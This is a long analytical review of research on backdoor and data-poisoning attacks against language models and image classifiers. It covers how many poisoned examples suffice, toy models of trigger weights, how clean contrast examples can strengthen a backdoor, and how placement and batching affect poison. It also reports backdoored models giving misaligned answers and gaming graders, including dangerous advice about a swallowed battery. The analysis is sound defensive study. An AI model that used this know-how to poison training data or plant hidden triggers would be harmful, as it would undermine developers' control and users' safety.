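|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% |
| 23 | 4.0% | 92% |

A model with 7 billion parameters reached 58% with five poisoned examples and was close to its maximum with 15. These results show that a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough in a very small set, where they can make up several percent of the data. Lelle never changed the number of clean examples, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters.

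The count also varied with details unrelated to the amount of data. Lelle trained only a small set of parameters added to the model. Halving the number of these parameters reduced the success rate of 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53%. With a different trigger, 25 examples had a success rate of 79%. Lelle also went through the data five or six times during training, so each poisoned example had more influence than in the single pass that Souly and colleagues used.

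Clarke and colleagues studied a much simpler setting, images of handwritten digits, and found that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent. They also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, but the threshold was about 750 to 1,000.

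### Harder behaviors and later training

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behavior, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also did not put their models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, although a small simulation suggested that such training can weaken a backdoor.

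Hu and colleagues tested both complications by planting a harmful agent behavior during pretraining and then putting the models through several stages of clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of three model sizes. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 21% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each model was trained on a different amount of clean text, and Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so chance could account for much of the difference. The type of trigger also had a large effect. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model carried out the action on 93% of prompts with one trigger and 11% with another.

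This shows that 250 documents are not enough for every pretraining attack. It isn't a failed replication of the 250-document result, because the behavior, the training and the measure of success were all different. The results don't show whether 250 documents failed to create the backdoor or post-training removed it, because the attack rarely appears before post-training even when it works well afterward. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks.

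Attacks without a trigger seem to behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that a model's preference for the entity favored by the planted comments grew gradually with the amount of poison, with no sharp threshold. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundred times as much poison therefore had about six times the effect.

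The poisoned count and the poisoned share rose together in that comparison, so it doesn't show which matters. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then removed more than half of the shift at the highest dose. Larger models kept proportionally less of the shift, although they had kept more of the agent backdoor.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data during fine-tuning can weaken an attack meant to change how a model treats chosen entities. But this defense requires enough trusted clean data, which a developer with a small dataset or a rare subject may not have.

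## Why a fixed count can be enough

In the gibberish and language-switching experiments, adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor. A model with one parameter shows how this can happen and what it depends on.

### A weight that only poisoned examples change

As an invented illustration, suppose a model has a weight *w* for a trigger phrase that clean data never contain. At *w* = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at *w* = 1 it produces the unwanted behavior in full. Each poisoned example closes a fraction *r* of the remaining gap:

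*w* ← *w* + *r*(1 − *w*)

Clean examples don't contain the phrase, so training on them leaves *w* where it was. After *m* poisoned examples,

*w* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

| Poisoned examples | *w* with *r* = 0.02 | *w* with *r* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The size of the training set, *N*, doesn't appear in the formula, so these values are the same for 1,000 examples and for a billion.

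An average behaves differently because every example affects it. Suppose each clean example moves the same weight toward 0 by the same rule that poisoned examples move it toward 1. The weight then settles near the poisoned share of the dataset, which for 100 poisoned examples is about 0.1 in a set of 1,000 and 0.001 in a set of 100,000. Here, as with a trigger, the weight moves toward the poisoned share of the examples that affect it. For a made-up trigger, that share is 100% however much clean data there is, and the number of poisoned examples determines how close training gets to it.

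A high share of poisoned examples does not make up for having too few of them. Ten poisoned examples give a weight of only 0.18, even if they are half of a set of 20. Pallakonda and colleagues saw something similar in their agent, which never acquired the backdoor in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training set.

The illustration also shows why the required count depends on how the developer trains. Doubling *r* or going through the data twice gets the weight to 0.87 with 50 poisoned examples instead of 100. But the illustration exaggerates the effect of the learning rate. It implies that a rate 16 times as high would cut the required count to about a sixteenth, whereas Souly and colleagues measured a fall from 90 to 20.

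### When clean examples contain the trigger

The result holds only if no clean example opposes the trigger. Suppose the attacker instead picks an ordinary phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 clean examples, with nothing unusual after it. A million clean examples then include 100 with the phrase, and with 100 poisoned examples the weight ends up at about 0.49. With ten million clean examples, 1,000 contain the phrase, and the same 100 poisoned examples produce a weight of only 0.09. The attacker therefore has to add poison in proportion to the clean data, as in the classical theory.

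A real model could still tell the two kinds of example apart by other features, such as the phrase's position in the prompt. The trigger would then be the phrase together with those features, a combination that clean data might never contain.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and choose a label by the sign of the total. If the trigger lies in a direction where clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is always black, one poisoned example is enough at any dataset size. The example's length in that direction only has to exceed 1/√*C*, where *C* sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights.

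If clean data vary in the trigger's direction, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. For example, suppose *C* is 1, clean examples have a length of at most 1, and the cosine of the angle between each of them and the trigger is at most 0.01. The guarantee then requires a strength of about 10 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 100,000, compared with just over 1 if clean data do not vary in that direction. These figures cover the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the trigger as much as possible. Much weaker poisoned examples were enough on real datasets of spam, phishing sites and photographs. But Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a developer would notice the poisoned examples, and an extremely large input is easy to filter out.

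*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) calls a learning problem's room for extra patterns of this kind its memorization capacity, and shows that some natural problems have too little for any backdoor to work. It also proves that a backdoor can succeed against linear classifiers whose clean data leave some directions unused. As Peinemann and colleagues summarize this result, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the number of input dimensions and on how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the amount of clean data. That number can still be very large.

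### Weight decay and interference

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In the illustration, this erodes the trigger weight between one poisoned example and the next. If each step shrinks the weight by a fraction *d*, then in a long run it settles at

*rε*/(*rε* + *d*)

which depends on the poisoned share *ε*. With 100 evenly spread poisoned examples, *r* = 0.02 and a decay of one millionth per example, the final weight is:

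| Training examples | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.17 |

The same attack would probably fail at ten million examples, but someone who tested only the two smaller sets would conclude that only the count matters.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that when models were trained to match images with their captions, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, the success rate stayed high up to a million examples but declined at two and three million. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that dilution by clean data can go unnoticed when the number of poisoned examples is well above the minimum needed.

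A penalty on large weights can have the same effect as weight decay, depending on how the developer sets it. Peinemann and colleagues add up the errors on all examples, so a fixed penalty matters less as the dataset grows, and a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough. Many developers average the errors instead. If they keep the penalty the same as the dataset grows, one poisoned example in an unused direction needs a strength proportional to √*N*. At a fixed strength, the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, even though the classifier and the unused direction are the same.

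The illustration also assumes that learning other things doesn't change the trigger weight. But neural networks share parameters between tasks, so clean text can weaken a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch to German almost every time it saw the trigger, then trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data sometimes strengthens a backdoor instead.

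The illustration counts individual examples, but each training step uses a batch of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that successful poisoning depends on a certain number of successive steps that include poison. If a step with ten poisoned examples moved the weight no farther than a step with one, 100 poisoned examples packed into ten steps would give a weight of only 0.18. Ordinary pretraining has many more steps than poisoned examples, so few poisoned examples share a step, and the number of steps that include poison is close to the number of poisoned examples.

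### How feature learning makes a backdoor cheaper

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more developed explanation. It examines how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker controls only a small share of the data. A trigger's strength is how far it shifts an input, so a stronger trigger is more visible.

The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share *π* of one class, shifts those examples by a trigger of strength *α*, and labels them as the other class. A single artificial neuron then learns to separate the classes. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus the square of one feature, itself a weighted sum.

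Without the squared term, the neuron is a linear classifier. The poison gives it a weight on the trigger proportional to *πα*. A test input with the trigger is also shifted by *α*, so the effect on the output is proportional to

*πα* × *α* = *πα*²

To keep this constant as the share falls, the strength has to grow as *π*^(−1/2).

Feature learning means that training changes what a model detects in its input, as well as how it combines what it detects. In this model, the squared feature becomes a trigger detector. The poison gives it a weight proportional to *πα*², and its response to a triggered input is proportional to *α*². The effect is therefore

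*πα*² × *α*² = *πα*⁴

and the required strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4). If the share falls by a factor of 100, a linear model needs a trigger 10 times as strong, whereas a model that learns features needs one about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes when the share is small.

The calculation sets the detector's direction to match the trigger instead of letting training find it. To check whether training finds this direction, Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together in one setting, with 10% of a class poisoned. The detector's alignment with the trigger was between 0.64 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Partial alignment is often enough. With 1% of a class poisoned, the detector becomes the easier route once its alignment exceeds roughly 0.3. A fixed random feature in 10,000 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.01.

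### The image experiments

To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik used three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and variation of each class, then drew 10,000 artificial examples from bell-shaped distributions with the same statistics. They used these examples instead of the images to train the neuron.

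The required strength followed the predicted powers closely. With 1% of one class poisoned, or about 50 of the 10,000 examples, the attack success rates were:

| Data modeled on | Strength 1, features learned | Strength 1, linear | Strength 5, features learned | Strength 5, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 15% | 100% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 7% | 99% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 33% | 99% | 42% |

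Feature learning of the trigger may not be the only reason for the large gap at strength 1. On the MNIST data, accuracy on clean examples was 97% for the neuron with the squared feature and 85% for the linear one. The theory predicts equal accuracy when so little of the data is poisoned, so the two models apparently differed in some other way too.

Seddik and Seddik also compared a neural network that could learn features with the same network trained so that its features stayed nearly fixed. The network that could learn features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share they tested. In the experiments with the neuron, the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 36% of one class, or 0.5% to 18% of all the data. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was thousands of times smaller than the lowest of these.

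### Why this does not explain a constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the fixed count in language models. It explains why a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor, but not why the required count stays constant. Their formulas assume unlimited training data, so they include the share of examples that are poisoned but not the number. At a given trigger strength, the attack needs a fixed share. If the clean data grow a hundredfold, the attacker has to plant about a hundred times as many examples or make the trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

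Souly and colleagues did neither when they enlarged the Llama fine-tuning set, and the attack still worked. Model size can't explain this result, because the model was the same throughout. In the pretraining runs, though, a larger model might respond more strongly to the same phrase, which could compensate for the smaller share of poisoned data.

The formulas require a fixed share because the clean data vary in the trigger's direction. Many clean inputs contain a little of the trigger by chance and have correct labels, so they counteract the backdoor just as clean uses of an ordinary phrase would. The required strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. (In their commentary, Seddik and Seddik mistakenly describe directions with a lot of variation as easier for the attacker.) As that variation approaches zero, so does the required strength, at any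 share above zero.

A made-up phrase used to poison a language model is close to this limit, since clean text almost never contains it. With unlimited training, even a tiny share of poison would be enough. Real training is limited, so the number of poisoned examples also matters, because the model has to see enough of them to learn from them. Feature learning could lower that number by making each example more effective, but a theory that assumes unlimited data can't be used to work out by how much.

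### When a stronger trigger backfires

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and in testing. An attacker may have less freedom at test time, for example because a sticker on a stop sign is limited in size. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the strength of the test trigger and varies only that of the training trigger. It extends *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), which assumed that the data vary equally in every direction.

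They find that attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, reaches a peak and then declines. If the training trigger has a strength of 1, a model needs a weight of about 1 to account for the false label. If the strength is 10, a weight of 0.1 is enough. A test trigger of strength 1 then has only a tenth of the effect. A very weak training trigger also fails, because the model can't distinguish it from ordinary variation. For a linear model trained on squared error, the learned trigger weight has the form

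*Aα*/(*B* + *Cα*²)

where *α* is the training strength and, for small shares, *A* and *C* are proportional to the poisoned share. This *C* is unrelated to the one in Peinemann and colleagues' bound. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the best training trigger is 10 times as strong, yet it produces only a tenth of the weight. This theory, too, makes the attack depend on the poisoned share.

Accuracy on clean inputs improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the model can fit the poisoned examples without distorting what it has learned about the clean ones. For a given strength, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had reached the same conclusion for bell-shaped data in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*.

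Flynn and colleagues found all three effects in ResNet-18, a neural network for images, which they trained to tell airplanes from automobiles. They poisoned 5% of about 9,600 photographs by adding a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so there were only about three examples per dimension.

### Fewer examples per dimension

The ratio of examples to dimensions matters because a model trained on few examples fits some of their accidental features. Flynn and colleagues show that this adds noise to the model's output in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. In a linear classifier on the same photographs, this noise accounted for about 20% of the variation in the output.

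This noise pushes the attack success rate toward 50%. In the simplest case, the data vary equally in all directions, training uses squared error with almost no penalty, and each class average lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. With 5% poison and the same trigger strength in training and testing, the formulas give:

| Examples per dimension | Clean errors, strength 3 | Attack success, strength 3 | Clean errors, strength 6 | Attack success, strength 6 |
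|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 31% | 4% | 80% |
| 2 | 14% | 39% | 12% | 71% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 45% | 31% | 59% |

When the poisoned share is fixed and data become scarce, the weaker attack seems to become more effective and the stronger one becomes less effective. But the model also makes more mistakes without the trigger, and the trigger adds less to the error rate. At strength 3, it adds 27 percentage points when there are 100 examples per dimension and only 12 points when there are 1.1.

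If the attacker has a fixed number of poisoned examples instead, their share rises as the clean data shrink, and this can outweigh the noise. With 50 poisoned examples, 100 dimensions and a trigger of strength 6, the same formulas give a success rate of about 10% in a dataset of 10,000 and 89% in a dataset of 200. So when clean data vary in the trigger's direction, a small dataset can be far easier to poison with a given number of examples than a large one, which was not the case in the experiments with made-up trigger phrases.

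## When adding clean examples strengthens the poison

Extra clean data made little difference to backdoors with made-up triggers and weakened those whose trigger resembled something in the clean data. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data instead strengthened a backdoor, or enabled one that the poisoned examples could not create alone. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it more potent.

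### Number lists that teach German

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The transfer generally fails when teacher and student start from different models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both start from the same parameters and the teacher has moved a small step away, a student that imitates the teacher's output will almost always move partly in the same direction, whatever that output is about.

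Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael and kept only answers that consisted of five to ten integers, so the data contain no German words. These lists are the poisoned examples, and the name Michael is the trigger. The clean lists came from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned the original model on the lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

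The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. After training on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned lists.

The effect also appeared when the total stayed at 30,000 lists. The rate was zero with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. Replacing 21,000 poisoned lists with clean ones turned a harmless dataset into a harmful one. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact height or position of the peak.

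Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, so the extra training steps that come with a larger training set don't explain that mixture's result. Even 100,000 different poisoned lists gave at most 4%, and those few German answers were about as common for names the model had never seen in training. Clarke and colleagues did not repeat this control for intermediate amounts of clean data. The control is unnecessary for the runs with 30,000 lists, which all had the same number of steps.

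### Birds, graders and digits

The same pattern occurs without a teacher model:

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behavior measured | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | "Michael" | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grader | An instruction to pass the grading script | Gives malicious or dangerous answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
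| Mislabeled digits | A white patch in one corner | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment's poisoned examples, Michael asks for a bird species and gets one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. In the clean examples, James and Alice get names from the same book that are still current. After training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B tended to answer Michael's questions about energy or immigration in a 19th-century manner. The 71.9% is probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from Gemma that the scoring model had marked as positive, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rest had archaic fragments, though these too appeared only in answers to Michael.

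The grader experiment used low-stakes tasks in which the answer exploits the stated scoring rule, for example by writing a definition that is just a string of keywords. Each poisoned example came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model won't learn to do it unasked. Every training set had 970 examples. Under the inoculation prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when all the examples were poisoned, compared with 15.7% when only 194 were. In one answer from the 194-example case, the model told a user that a small child who may have swallowed a button battery needed no help.

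This is the smallest of the four increases. Clarke and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints for each run, which raises all the rates a little. A model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% this way, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The poison alone therefore did almost nothing, but the increase to 15.7% is too large to be explained by how they chose checkpoints.

In the digit experiment, the poisoned examples are images of 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The training set also contains correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The researchers tested whether the patch makes the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, which no training example shows. This happened for 9.8% of test images after training with 500 poisoned digits, and for 60.5% once the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. The backdoor became stronger even though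 the number of training steps was fixed, so the network trained on each poisoned digit only about eight times instead of 38.

With or without clean data, the network nearly always read patched digits 0 to 4 as 7. But without clean data, it also read 83.5% of the *unpatched* digits 0 to 4 as 7, because it had learned to associate the label 7 with those digits rather than with the patch. Adding clean images removed this error and taught the network to associate the wrong label with the patch.

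This resembles what Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code, where the bad examples have an effect on their own and clean data confine it to prompts with certain cues. Clarke and colleagues report a similar case with risky financial advice. Training on 1,500 examples without a trigger made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned. When the examples carried an inoculation prompt and the set also contained 30,000 ordinary instructions, the rate was 49% to 54% with the prompt and 3% to 5% without it. The poison in this dataset was already strong enough to cause misalignment without clean data.

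### Which clean examples help the attacker

The clean examples that strengthen a backdoor are contrast examples, which answer the same kind of request in the same format but without the name. The clean lists in the German experiment are one case. When all of those lists were replaced with general instruction data, such as requests for advice or explanations, the rate fell to zero.

Replacing only half of the contrast examples had a much smaller effect. With 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 other examples, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers to the instructions, and to 10.4% when the answers came with the dataset. Unrelated data can weaken this kind of backdoor without removing it, as long as some contrast examples remain.

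In the bird experiment, the poison worked best when the clean examples covered the same birds as the poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned examples and 4,800 clean ones that gave modern names for the same birds, Qwen3-8B adopted the old-fashioned persona in 60.1% of answers. This rose to 77.5% after the researchers corrected five wrong species in their list. The rate was about 40% when the clean examples named other birds and practically zero when they were general instruction data. In the digit experiment, the rate fell to 6.2% when the 9,000 additional correctly labeled images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of 0 to 4.

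In the grader experiment, clean examples didn't have to be closely matched to strengthen the poison. Poison alone produced 6.7% misalignment. Adding a general instruction dataset raised this to 9.7%, while adding closely matched clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Adding math word problems gave 6.0%, so they didn't strengthen the poison.

The trigger is just as necessary. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists in nine settings, the rate of German answers fell to zero in every one. In some of those settings, it had been above 90%.

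Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stayed nearly constant as clean data grew, but this result may depend on the contrast examples in their training sets. Without contrast examples, an attacker could need many more poisoned examples.

### A regression with two features

In the model with a single trigger weight, clean examples without the trigger changed nothing. They matter when a model has a second weight that could also account for the poison.

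Suppose a regression predicts how German an answer is, from 0 to 1, using two features. One is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers (the task), and the other is 1 if it contains "Michael" (the trigger). Their weights are *t* and *g*. There are *m* poisoned examples with both features and the value 1, and *k* contrast examples with only the task and the value 0. Ridge regression minimizes

*m*(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *kt*² + *λ*(*t*² + *g*²)

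where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without contrast examples, the two features always occur together, so the data say something only about the sum *t* + *g*. The penalty is lowest when the weights share that sum equally, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The trigger weight is then

*g* = *m*/(2*m* + *λ*)

Contrast examples push *t* toward zero, because they contain the task but no German. The trigger is then the only feature left that can fit the poisoned examples, and with very many contrast examples its weight approaches

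*g* = *m*/(*m* + *λ*)

For *m* = 100 and *λ* = 10:

| Contrast examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.91 |

When Michael asks for a short story, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the answer depends only on the trigger weight. Without clean examples for contrast, that weight is *m*/(2*m* + *λ*), which stays below one half however many poisoned examples, *m*, are added.

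The example also reproduces the rise and fall as the number of poisoned examples grows. In a fixed total of 200 examples, the trigger weight is 0.64 with 20 poisoned examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.49 with 200. It starts low because there is little German to learn, and it falls later because, with too few contrast examples, the other weights learn part of the German response too.

But this version less than doubles the trigger weight, whereas the German answers went from 0% to 72%. Clarke and colleagues get a larger change by assuming that the model represents the task much more strongly than a mere name. A strong feature needs only a small weight to have a given effect, so it costs less in penalty, and training on poison alone assigns nearly all the German to the task. In their version, the fraction of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger is

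*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*m* + *c*/(*a* + *qk*))

Here *a* and *c* are the penalties on using the task and the trigger, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean prompts that match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger. Setting *a* = *c* = *λ* and *q* = 1 gives the simpler example. With *q* = 1 and the values they chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 contrast examples. Because they picked these constants by hand, the closeness of 0.76 to 72% isn't evidence for the model. The prediction that unrelated data have no effect is more useful, and it held for the German lists and the bird names.

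The formula fits the position of the peak less well. For a large fixed total, it puts the peak at a poisoned share of √*q*/(1 + √*q*), which is 50% when *q* = 1. The clean lists answer the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones, so *q* should be near 1 and the peak near 50%. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require *q* to be only about 0.2 to 0.3. Either the lists differ more than they appear to, or something outside the formula shifts the peak. The German runs also used no weight decay, so the penalty in the formula represents the general tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to where it started.

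Measurements inside the network give the account some independent support. The German instruction shifts the original model's internal activity by 736 in a particular direction, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far two students had moved in that direction. The student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved by 100 on prompts with "Michael" and by 51 on prompts with other names, too little to affect its answers. The student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved by 600 on prompts with "Michael" and hardly at all on the others. So the poison alone shifted the model slightly toward German whatever the name, and the clean data made the shift much larger but limited it almost entirely to "Michael".

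### Where the effect stops

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed several hundred poisoned ones:

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

The regression has a similar minimum, because even with unlimited contrast, *m*/(*m* + *λ*) is small when *m* is small. However, the boundary between 400 and 500 poisoned lists is noisy. When Clarke and colleagues trained three more models on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, one reached 30% and the other two stayed at zero.

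Near this minimum, clean lists dilute the poison as usual. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, 0% and 6% with 100,000, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. The regression can't produce this decline because more contrast never lowers its trigger weight.

The cause may be how training groups examples into batches. The model learned from batches of 128, so with 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, a batch contained only 0.64 poisoned lists on average. The backdoor never appeared with batches of 64 or fewer, even though those runs took more steps. With batches of 256 it appeared in all three runs, though once at only 2%. But the backdoor can't strictly require one poisoned example per batch, because the model still reached at least 42% with 1,500 poisoned lists and 400,000 clean ones, an average of only 0.48 per batch.

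The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, also affects how strongly a model picks up a trait from its training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that data from a teacher model push another language model slightly but consistently toward the teacher's trait, and that only optimizers that scale the step for each parameter separately amplify this push. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent, Gemma answered in German 0% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% in the standard runs. They acknowledge that the plain runs may have trained too little.

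At the other extreme, the attack works without any clean data if there is enough poison. Gemma began to learn the backdoor at about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, where its best rate averaged 26%, and reached 100% at 200,000. The regression doesn't explain this either.

### What a test on part of the data can miss

In these experiments, an attacker needed more poisoned examples when clean data were scarce, the opposite of what is usually expected with small datasets. With 2,500 poisoned lists among 97,500 clean ones, Gemma answered Michael in German 92% of the time in a single run. With 3,000 poisoned lists among 27,000 clean ones, the average best rate was 42.7%, even though both the number and the share of poisoned lists were higher. With no clean lists, the attacker needed tens of thousands of poisoned ones. Training also ran longer on the larger sets, which may explain some of the gap between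 92% and 42.7%.

A small dataset rarely gives this protection by itself. If 100 of 3,000 customer emails are poisoned, the other 2,900 are probably contrast examples already. The protection appears when nearly every example carries the trigger, as when a contractor delivers 5,000 examples that all use one template. A developer might fine-tune a test model on that delivery alone, find nothing wrong, and merge it with 100,000 similar examples from other suppliers. A model trained on the merged set could have a backdoor triggered by the contractor's template, even though no one changed the contractor's examples.

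This can happen unintentionally because, as Clarke and colleagues point out, developers train models on the combined output of several specialized ones. If the model that supplies the legal answers has an unwanted trait, the legal questions could act as the trigger and the other models' answers as contrast. Removing the suspect examples doesn't always remove the trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found some small sets of prompts where dropping the prompts did not remove an inherited behavior, but having another model write the answers did.

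The evidence so far comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, with poisoned data that the researchers built. They did not test pretraining, where a corpus usually holds so much ordinary text that it probably provides enough contrast. For fine-tuning, a developer can test the merged set instead of each delivery, but that helps only if the test prompts include the trigger. The model that answered Michael in German 72% of the time never did so for James, Alice or a user without a name.

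## Where poisoned examples are placed

The same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects, depending on when the model trains on them and which inputs they resemble. Attackers rarely control when the model sees the examples, because developers usually shuffle their data. Attackers have much more control over which inputs the examples resemble.

### Early, late or spread out

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of order in their Llama fine-tuning runs. They shuffled the poisoned examples among the rest, or placed them in a block at the start or the end, together with the matching refusals of harmful requests. The attack worked best with shuffling, in sets of both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Blocks at the start mostly failed, because the model lost the backdoor while training on the harmless instructions that followed. After 100,000 of those instructions, the attack's success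 rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

When a block of poisoned examples comes at the end of training, no clean training follows that could undo its effect. A block of 100 poisoned examples worked about as well there as the same number spread out, but a block of 20 failed, even though 20 at the start created a backdoor that partly survived the rest of the run. The blocks were alike, so the clean training beforehand must have made the backdoor harder to learn. In line with this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in the sets of 1,000 than in the sets of 10,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean training moves the parameters to a place from which the behavior is harder to reach, but they say they have no good explanation.

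Part of the advantage of spreading may come from the number of updates. The model changed its parameters once per batch of 32 examples, and a block of 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fills only about two batches. On average, 20 poisoned examples would reach this many updates:

| Training examples | Updates in the run | Updates with poison, spread out | Updates with poison, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
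| 1,000 | 31 | 15 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 313 | 19 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 20 | 2 |

This can't explain why 20 examples did better at the start than at the end, since either block gets two updates.

Going by the table, order should matter less in a short run, because a block at the start of a 31-update run has only 29 clean updates after it, compared with more than 3,100 in the longest run. Yet blocks at the start mostly failed even in sets of 1,000, so a few dozen clean updates seem to be enough to undo most of the damage. This makes it harder to explain why spread-out poison works. In a set of 100,000 with 30 poisoned examples, about 100 updates separate one poisoned example from the next, and the attack still works most of the time. Perhaps a model that sees poisoned examples in between clean ones has to learn a version of the backdoor that clean training doesn't disturb, but nobody seems to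 have tested this.

A falling learning rate also weakens poison placed at the end of training. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate linearly during training, blocks of poison at the end became ineffective. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last 200 examples get an average of about 10% of the starting rate in a set of 1,000, but only about 1% in a set of 10,000.

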